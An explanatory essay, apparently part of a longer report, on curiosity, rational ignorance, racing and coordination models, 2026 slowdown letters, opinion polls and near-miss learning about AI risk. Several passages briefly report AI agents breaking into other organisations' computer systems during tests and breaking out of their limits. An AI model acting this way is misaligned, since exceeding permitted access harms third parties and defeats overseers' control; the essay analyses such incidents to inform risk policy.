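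No single motive explains these results. Participants used the strong button even though a weaker one was available, and in later experiments they still shocked themselves when they had help thinking of something pleasant. Eder and colleagues therefore doubt that participants were mainly escaping their thoughts, and suggest that they were curious about the shocks and their own reactions to them. However, participants did not prefer the random button, although the Pandora effect might lead one to expect that they would. Those who found the wait more boring also gave themselves more shocks.

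Boredom alone cannot explain the pen results, because all the students waited in the same kind of room and only the stickers differed. But a bored person might find an unpredictable pen more entertaining than a predictable one, and the experiments can't easily separate that from a wish to know.

Participants may also have doubted that anything bad would happen. Lau's team never delivered the shocks, and afterwards asked most participants, though not those in the first experiment, how strongly they had expected to receive one. On a scale up to 5, 89% answered 3 or more, but the average was 3.67, so many were less than certain.

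Even participants who fully expected a shock had good reason to think it would do them no lasting harm, since they were in a university laboratory and had signed a consent form. Similarly, a person who tries a new AI product may assume that somebody has checked it. That assumption saves effort and is usually right, but its reliability depends on the quality of the checks.

Curiosity about unpleasant things is also selective. Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, offered students a choice between small versions of two pictures and then showed them the one they picked at full size. Students chose scenes of violence or accidents involving several people over neutral pictures 62% of the time, close-ups of injuries 43% of the time, and dangerous animals 35% of the time. *A Curious Case of Curiosity* (2020) notes that studies of curiosity seem to contradict each other, with some finding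 that it leads to misery and others to happiness.

### When curiosity is a good strategy

Someone who knows little about their surroundings has good reason to explore them. Suppose a person will eat lunch in a town ten times. The familiar café is worth 5 points a visit. A new café is equally likely to be worth 8 points every visit or 0 every visit. For a single lunch, the familiar café is better because the new one averages only 4 points. But over ten lunches, the person can try the new café once and return only if it is good. This gives an even chance of 80 points (ten good lunches) or 45 (one bad lunch and nine familiar ones), an average of 62.5, compared with 50 for staying with the familiar café.

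People rarely know enough to calculate the value of each experiment, so a general liking for new information could be a reasonable substitute. It would sometimes lead them to click on a picture of a cockroach, but such mistakes do little harm, and the benefits of curiosity can be large. Lau's team cite a meta-analysis in which curiosity predicted students' academic performance even after accounting for intelligence.

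This argument holds only if the person survives the bad outcomes. If a bad lunch at the new café were fatal, trying it would give an even chance of 80 points or nothing, for an average of 40, and the person should stay away. Exploring is worthwhile because the person can go back, so curiosity is a good strategy for learning about most technologies but a poor one when the first failure could be irreversible.

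Learning does not always end curiosity, either. Unlike a meal, which satisfies hunger, an answer can reveal new gaps in knowledge and lead to further questions, as FitzGibbon and colleagues point out. This helps keep science going, but it also means that a research programme may have no natural point at which its members feel they know enough.

### Scientists and the prospect of discovery

Hsee and Ruan thought their results were particularly relevant to scientists because scientists are highly curious. In Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us*, Hsee asks whether people study how to alter the human genome or build new weapons partly to satisfy their curiosity, without paying enough attention to the risks. None of his experiments involved scientists' decisions about research, so they can't show whether this happens.

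The best-known testimony comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he advised the American government against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, partly because the existing design looked unlikely to work. Two years later, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. At a hearing on his security clearance in 1954, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said this was how it had happened with the atomic bomb.

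Oppenheimer's change of mind fits Loewenstein's idea that curiosity grows as an answer comes within reach. But the government was questioning Oppenheimer's loyalty partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, so it was in his interest to give a technical reason for his views rather than a political one. Curiosity was also far from the only motive for either weapon. The atomic bomb project began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb shortly before the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

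In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton used almost the same word about AI. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, describes his conversation with Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of AI. Hinton said he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

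This is unusually direct evidence of a researcher who foresaw serious harm, continued anyway and named curiosity as the reason, but it is only one remark by one person. Hinton also said that he did not expect AI to reach human level before 2070, so the danger may also have seemed remote to him. When he left Google in 2023, he explained his work differently, saying that somebody else would have done it if he had not. That reason has nothing to do with curiosity.

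People don't always report their own motives accurately, and curiosity is a flattering motive for a scientist to claim. Salaries, prestige and competition could lead to the same decisions. To separate these motives, one could look at which projects AI researchers choose when pay and prospects are similar, or at whether they lose interest in a dangerous question once another team has published the answer. The published answer should satisfy someone driven by curiosity, while someone who wanted credit or profit might still want to build their own version.

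### Why people try new technologies

Research on technology adoption has paid more attention to usefulness and ease of use than to curiosity. But the American sociologist Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, described the first people to adopt one as venturesome and able to cope with a high degree of uncertainty. In 2012, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues found that enjoyment helped explain why people in Hong Kong used the internet on their phones. They argued that novelty contributes to this enjoyment and wears off with experience.

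Enjoyment is not the same as curiosity, however, and neither of these accounts concerns a product that users believed to be dangerous. Smoking is a closer comparison. FitzGibbon and colleagues cite two studies in which curiosity about smoking predicted who would later start. Almost everyone who starts smoking has heard that it is harmful. Curiosity probably matters most for the first cigarette and addiction for later ones.

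Usefulness and habit may similarly replace curiosity as the reason people use AI products. Someone who tries a chatbot to see what it can do will mostly satisfy their curiosity within a few days, and will keep using it only if it helps or entertains them. But companies release new models every few months, and each release creates a new gap between what people know about AI and what they want to know. Even people who distrust AI may want to try the latest system, partly to find out whether they are right. Adoption figures include these people along with enthusiasts, so a large number of first-time users is weak evidence that the public thinks AI is safe.

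### Risks to oneself and risks to others

Hsee, Ruan and Lau's participants risked a brief, mild shock to themselves. A developer who builds a dangerous system to see whether it will work may be risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it. People may be less willing to satisfy their curiosity when the risk falls on others. In a 2014 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, people demanded more money to give an anonymous stranger extra electric shocks than to receive the shocks themselves. Researchers could test whether this holds for curiosity by repeating Lau's experiment with the shocks going to someone else.

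The victims of a future AI accident are much less vivid than a stranger in the next room, though. Nobody knows who they would be, and they may never exist, while the answer to a technical question may be only weeks away. The developer also gets most of the profit and the pleasure of discovery, while most of the harm falls on others. And if any one of many research groups can go ahead alone, the least cautious group may do so out of curiosity even if all the others hold back.

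Research also takes much longer than clicking a pen. A team needs months of planning, a budget and the approval of managers to train a large AI system. It therefore has plenty of time to predict the consequences before choosing, a step that reduced clicking in Hsee and Ruan's last experiment. By Oppenheimer's account, physicists also had time to discuss the consequences, but didn't do so until after the bomb worked.

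## How can individually reasonable choices add up to a reckless one?

A society could build a dangerous AI system even if nobody in it misjudged the danger. Voters, investors and developers would only have to make choices that were sensible for them, given what everyone else was doing.

### Why voters stay uninformed

Learning about AI policy takes time, and a voter gets very little in return. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the American economist Bryan Caplan imagines someone who could spend an hour studying politicians' records and then vote for a candidate whose policies would be worth $100 more to them. One vote matters only if it breaks a tie, so if the chance of that is one in a million, the hour is worth a hundredth of a cent. Choosing to skip it is called rational ignorance.

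American voters know little about politics. Caplan cites figures from the 1990s showing that 94% of adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 39% could name both of their senators and 30% knew how long members of the House of Representatives serve.

This ignorance need not lead to bad policy if voters' mistakes cancel out. Suppose 10% of voters are well informed and the other 90% toss a coin. In a large electorate, each of two candidates gets about 45% of the vote from the coin-tossers, so the informed voters decide the result. But if 60% of the uninformed vote for the same candidate, that candidate gets 54% of the total vote from them alone and wins whatever the informed voters do.

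Caplan thinks voters do err in the same direction, and he calls his explanation rational irrationality. People enjoy some beliefs more than others, and they are less careful about the truth when a mistake does them little harm. A surgeon who believed that alcohol did not affect their work would soon face lawsuits and lose patients, but the same surgeon can vote on a false belief about foreign trade and lose nothing.

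In Caplan's example, a trade barrier makes every voter $1,000 worse off, but believing in it gives each of them $10 worth of satisfaction. If *p* is the chance that one person's vote decides the election, the belief benefits that person as long as:

$10 − p × $1,000 > 0

This holds whenever *p* is below 1%, as it is in any large election. So everyone can vote for the barrier and end up $990 worse off.

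Critics doubt that people choose their errors, even unconsciously. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* argues that ignorance explains these errors, and that Caplan had no evidence for blaming emotion or ideology. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, points out that many people hold political beliefs with great certainty, though someone who is merely uninformed should be unsure. The dispute matters for AI because clear information should help people who are only ignorant, but people who enjoy a belief may resist information that contradicts it.

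Caplan also measures the public's errors by comparing its opinions with those of economists, who can be wrong. In a 1996 survey, the public took the threat of unemployment from new technology fairly seriously and economists did not. Caplan counted this as a public bias, but it is far from clear that the public would be wrong to worry about unemployment from powerful AI.

One person's opinion about AI risk has as little effect as one vote. People can therefore believe whatever suits them, perhaps that experts have the problem under control, or that they themselves are among the few who can see disaster coming. Rational irrationality predicts that people will form these beliefs carelessly, but not whether they will be too calm or too fearful.

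### Investors, employees and executives

Investors have more to gain from AI than most voters, but hardly more influence. Someone with $10,000 in an AI company makes $1,000 when the shares rise by 10%. Selling the shares would not noticeably slow the company, because somebody else would buy them. Many people are in this position, because roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

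Employees of AI laboratories have a more direct effect. Suppose one engineer's work raises the probability of human extinction by 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Rounding such a small number to zero may seem reasonable. Jones valued an American life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding this risk would be worth only $100 to the engineer, which is trivial compared with a salary.

But about 8 billion other people would bear the same extra risk, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Rounding the risk to zero is therefore reasonable only for someone who gives almost no weight to other people's lives. A thousand such engineers would also together raise the risk by about one percentage point.

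A better defence is that the company would quickly replace an engineer who left. If 99% of the extra risk would arise anyway, the engineer's contribution falls, but only to 800 expected deaths. The engineer may also believe that AI will save enough lives to outweigh the harm, for example by speeding up medical research. That could be right, but an engineer who calls their share of the harm negligible because thousands of others work on the system should think the same about their share of any cures.

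A few executives and political leaders can change the risk by much more, but the cost to themselves may still be small compared with what they stand to gain. An executive who valued their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times Jones's figure, would put the cost of an extra 1% risk of death at $10 million, and the founder of a successful AI company could make far more. So a selfish executive could estimate the danger correctly and still go ahead.

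### Racing at the expense of safety

Executives who do care about the danger still have competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

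A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e* ÷ μ. But it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely. This costs it ε ÷ *n*. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

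s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, they settle at the safety level it gives. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Because both teams cut safety by the same amount, neither gains an advantage, and each still wins half the time. Each team scores 0.25 on average, compared with the 0.5 it would have averaged if both had taken full precautions.

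The formula gives these results for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% |

The danger grows with the number of teams and with how hostile they are to each other. It shrinks when capability matters more, because skimping on safety then gives less of an advantage.

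Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, both teams take full precautions if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for having AI companies disclose more about their progress, although the researchers acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

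The model shows that a race can be dangerous even if nobody makes a mistake, but not how dangerous the real one is. Nobody has measured *e* for the leading AI companies, and the risk in the table depends heavily on it. For example, two teams take no risks at all when *e* is 0.5.

### When every rival expects to lose

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the possible catastrophe makes no difference to which developers want to go first, even though one might expect a terrible enough catastrophe to stop them from racing.

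His model has two rivals, and the first to deploy the AI becomes the leader. The AI is worth *V* if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each rival *D*. The leader also pays the cost of the investment, *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the AI's value. Their expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

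Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything, so *S* is close to zero. Suppose *V* is 20, π is 0.8, *D* is 100, *I* is 8 and *S* is zero. The leader's expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and the follower's is −20. Both expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose less, so each would rather go first. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −32 and −40. The leader would still be better off by 8, because the catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

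With these numbers, leading is better than following whenever *V* is above I ÷ π = 10. But the leader gains only when *V* is above (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π = 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". Doubling *D*, the harm from the catastrophe, raises the upper limit to 60, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If a rival's AI had only a 0.7 chance of being safe, the follower's payoff would be −30, and the advantage of leading would rise from 8 to 18. Tan calls the extra 10 the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most may be in the greatest hurry to build it. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each may sincerely believe that their own company is the safest,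 although they cannot all be right.

### Do race models assume the rivalry?

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither rival deploys. In that case both get 0, which is better than −12 or −20. A developer confident that the other would wait should therefore wait too. In the suicide region, the prize alone is too small to justify deploying, and each rival deploys only because it expects the other to. The model assumes that expectation, so it cannot explain where the rivalry came from.

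Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached a different conclusion in a 2025 study. They modelled the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the AI race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to keep going. This may be true today, but expectations can change, especially if each side can check what the other is doing.

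Restraint is harder if the prize is larger. If *V* is 50, the leader can expect 40 − 20 − 8 = 12, so each rival would want to deploy even if it were certain that the other would wait. But if both rush and each has an even chance of being first, they average −4, compared with 0 if both wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by deploying whatever the other does, but both do worse than if both had waited. Trust alone would not solve this, and the rivals would need to change the payoffs, such as through a binding agreement.

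Tan also assumes that waiting does nothing to make the rival's AI safer. Yet a rival under less pressure might spend longer on testing, as it would in Armstrong's model if there were fewer teams. If *V* is 20 and waiting raises the rival's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, the follower's payoff is −10, which is better than the leader's −12. The size of the catastrophe would then affect the decision after all.

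The other assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the follower got 30% of the AI's value, leading would be worth −16.8 and following −15.2, so neither would want to go first. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap with American ones, so being first has not kept competitors out so far. Tan has in mind a system far more capable than today's, which might still keep them out.

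### One optimist is enough

Even developers who aren't rivals can make a reckless collective choice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Because one person's approval is enough, the most optimistic member effectively makes the decision for the whole group.

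Suppose five laboratories are each able to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, and the true value of publishing it is −1. No laboratory knows this. Each makes its own estimate, with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory will publish if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is about 16%. For *N* laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is:

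1 − (1 − 0.159)^N

The chance that at least one laboratory publishes is 58% with five laboratories and 82% with ten. None of them is biased, since each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, the chance of publishing would fall to about 3%.

The curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes. AI researchers read many of the same papers and move between companies, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five laboratories made exactly the same error, the chance would return to 16%. Laboratories can also allow for the curse without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad projects are equally common and errors are about as large as the differences between projects, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1, instead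 of above 0.

One example is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that people who defied the majority have often done much good, and lists Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among its examples. Bostrom's team concede that history may support this view, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. The examples also don't quite fit the model, because Tubman and Schindler opposed people who did not share their aims, whereas the curse concerns people who share the same aims and disagree only about how to achieve them.

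The essay adds that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor danger when it comes to weapons, because the possible harms are widely understood. But in the late 1970s, the staff of the American magazine the *Progressive* figured out how the hydrogen bomb works and published the explanation, because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and each had decided not to reveal it.

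### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

Several AI companies said in 2026 that competition was keeping them from slowing down. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders among them. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development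 (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare a mechanism for later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. He told reporters that this was "in everyone's interest".

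The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies believe they are in a race, but weaker evidence that competition leaves them no choice. Executives have an interest in saying they have no choice, because it excuses their companies for continuing, and signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice. OpenAI also paused some of its training after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, which shows that a leading company can stop for a while on its own.

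An engineer who resigns alone may change nothing, because one person's choice hardly matters. Signing the letter let ordinary employees speak as a group, and a thousand engineers are much harder to replace or ignore than one.

American companies and policymakers also argue that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. In Tan's terms, they are comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's. This is a serious argument against the United States slowing down alone, if Chinese developers would carry on regardless. It does not count against a slowdown that both countries could verify, because the alternative to racing would then be that neither goes ahead, not that one falls behind. It also does not show that American companies need to race each other. OpenAI could wait for Anthropic without either falling behind a Chinese company, provided both had a large enough lead.

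In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Verification would help most in the suicide region, where each developer needs only to be confident that the others are waiting. But each company would also learn from it how far ahead or behind it was, and in Armstrong's model that information makes teams take more risks. Tan expects the same problem near the end of a race, when a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

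Even companies that trusted each other might fail to agree on a pause. Bostrom's team point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can spoil a joint plan. Suppose a pause would have a true value of +1, and each of five companies judges it with the same random errors as before. There is then a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly think the pause harmful and refuse to join. The more companies a pause needs, the more likely one will spoil it.

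### When rivals hold back

Competitors sometimes show restraint. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the agreement until February 1975, when they met at a conference at Asilomar, California, and settled on guidelines for resuming the work. More recently, after two studies that some people thought might help the makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information. Bostrom and colleagues cite both as ways of overcoming the unilateralist's curse without a law.

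These cases show that people can be cautious even when they are competing, but the scientists had less at stake than AI companies do. A microbiologist who waited a few months risked losing credit for a discovery, while an AI company that waits may lose customers and investors. Its competitors also may not have to publish anything that would show whether they are waiting too.

Companies can also hold back without any agreement. Tan describes work by the economist Helen Weeds, who found that two firms racing for a patent may both delay if the technology is uncertain enough, like marathon runners who keep pace with each other because neither wants to sprint too early. In her model, however, only the firm that moves too soon bears the loss from its mistake, whereas waiting would not protect a firm from a catastrophe that harms everyone.

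Governments can sometimes make their own companies wait, even during a race with another country. In the summer of 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The US government accepted these delays despite its fear of losing ground to China. But the delays applied to models the companies had already built, and officials can see a public release much more easily than the training of a company's next system.

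## What do people believe about the risks of AI, and do incidents change it?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and more expect harm from it than good. Many already held these views in the spring of 2026, before the public learned that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. A poll from that autumn therefore gives little evidence about whether those incidents changed opinion, unless the same pollster had asked the same question earlier.

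### What Americans said in autumn 2026

In an Associated Press-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

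Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More feared people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than AI agents doing so on their own (33%). Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

In an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* on 9–13 October, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for themselves, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The first two answers can both be right, since a person may save an hour a day with a chatbot and still expect AI to put other people out of work. But optimism bias could produce the same pattern, because people tend to think misfortunes will happen to somebody else.

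Few people want AI development to continue at full speed, but the share who want to stop it depends on the options a survey gives them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September, in which 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. People who want AI to slow down but not stop have no obvious answer when asked to choose between pausing and continuing.

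### What the answers mean

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that asked different questions. It used only probability samples, in which pollsters pick people at random rather than let them volunteer. Polls of volunteers can be very misleading. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did. YouGov, which conducts the CBS polls and many others on AI, recruits volunteers and adjusts the results to resemble the population.

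In every survey Roser examined, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited than concerned, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Without that middle option, some of the 37% would have had to choose a side.

Questions about concern are especially hard to interpret, because someone can be very concerned about an unlikely event if it would be terrible enough. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. Roser reasonably concludes from the 73% who expressed concern that most Americans believe there is a risk, but that figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is.

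Other pollsters asked about likelihood. Public First found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of those polled named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

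One explanation is that many people don't mean such answers literally, since ticking "likely" takes a second and nobody will check. Another is that they mean it but think they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* when he talked about AI and then told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." That is close to rational ignorance, and it would explain why someone might spend little time on a frightening belief. Jain's figures can't distinguish these explanations. A pollster could by asking the same people what they would give up to reduce the danger.

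### Do people who use AI worry less?

Chapman University surveys Americans every year about what they fear. In the spring of 2026, AI entered the top ten for the first time. Fear that it would harm the political process came third, and fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* adds that people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The reporter could not tell from the data whether using AI had made them trust it or whether people who like technology had been more willing to use it.

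A poll in March supports the Chapman result. YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be entirely or mostly negative, compared with 47% of all adults. But people who use AI more, or say they know more about it, may be more worried about extinction. In an older YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, based on a survey from late 2024, reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone.

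Perhaps people who use AI see its everyday benefits and also understand better what it might become. Or the first enthusiasts, who had read a lot about AI, may have differed from the much larger group who use it now. To find out whether use itself changes people's minds, a researcher would have to follow the same people from before they started using AI.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Experts give much lower probabilities of extinction than the public's answers seem to imply, and superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, give lower ones still. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The participants exchanged arguments for months, and the institute rewarded persuasive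 ones, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer.

Superforecasters have a forecasting record and most experts do not, which is some reason to trust them more. But they earned that record on questions that were usually answered within a year or two, such as those about elections or prices. On one of the tournament's short-term questions, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

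The institute has since set up a larger panel. In 2026, it concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel when AI would outperform professionals in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do.

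Experts who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger, because when AI becomes very capable is a separate question from how likely it is to then cause a catastrophe. The institute found little relation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. But errors about timing still matter for planning. A forecaster who expected powerful AI in 2050 and now expects it in 2035 should expect fifteen fewer years in which to make it safer. Their estimate of risk should rise unless they also think safety research has sped up.

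### Why informed people disagree

Whether new evidence can settle the argument about AI risk depends on what people disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. The models broke each guest's reasoning into premises and sorted these into definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and looked for pairs of premises that could not both be true.

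Optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that an AI assistant could protect its user from manipulation much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy argues controlling AI permanently would require the most complex software ever written to contain no errors for a century or more, and that an existential failure leaves no second chance.

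In debates about AI companions, by contrast, values and definitions mattered much more. Two people may agree that a chatbot made someone feel less lonely but disagree about whether that counts as companionship, and more data would not resolve their disagreement.

Koçak's team had two people check the models' work for a sample of thirty speakers. But guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. The models had to infer these, so they could have missed some disagreements about values. Guests may also have private reasons for their views, and one host's guests are not a representative sample of experts, still less of voters.

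Even if the dispute over extinction does depend on forecasts and causes, an incident in which AI agents act without permission may not help settle it if it ends without disaster, because both sides can explain that outcome. LeCun could cite the containment as an example of countermeasures working, and Yampolskiy could reply that people contained the system only because it was not yet very capable.

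### How people learn from a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. In a 2008 experiment by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants, some of whom worked for NASA, judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or was saved by luck from a fault that would have destroyed it. Participants rated the lucky manager nearly as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one who failed.

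In a second experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through weather that might wreck its wheels. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather undamaged were much more willing to drive. They had the same information about the odds as the other participants, but it worried them less.

The effect of a lucky escape can depend on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later ran experiments that compared two descriptions of a hurricane. People who read only that the storm had passed and left a house unharmed became less inclined to buy insurance, while those who also read about signs of how close the damage had come became more inclined to buy it. An escape seems to make people more cautious if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and more confident if they see only that no disaster occurred.

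Some of this confidence is justified, because a near miss is evidence that the danger can pass harmlessly. Suppose a company thinks its AI agents have either a 1% or a 20% chance of breaking out of their limits each year, and that a breakout has either a 10% or a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If it considers the two figures in each pair equally likely, the averages are 10.5% and 30%, so the yearly risk of disaster is 10.5% × 30%, or about 3.2%.

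Then some agents break out and cause no disaster. The company should lower its estimate that a breakout ends in disaster from 30% to about 24%. But a breakout was twenty times as likely under the 20% figure as under the 1% figure, so the company should also raise its estimate of the yearly chance of a breakout, from 10.5% to about 19%. Someone who considers only the lack of a disaster will miss this second correction. With both corrections, the yearly risk of disaster is 19% × 24%, or about 4.6%.

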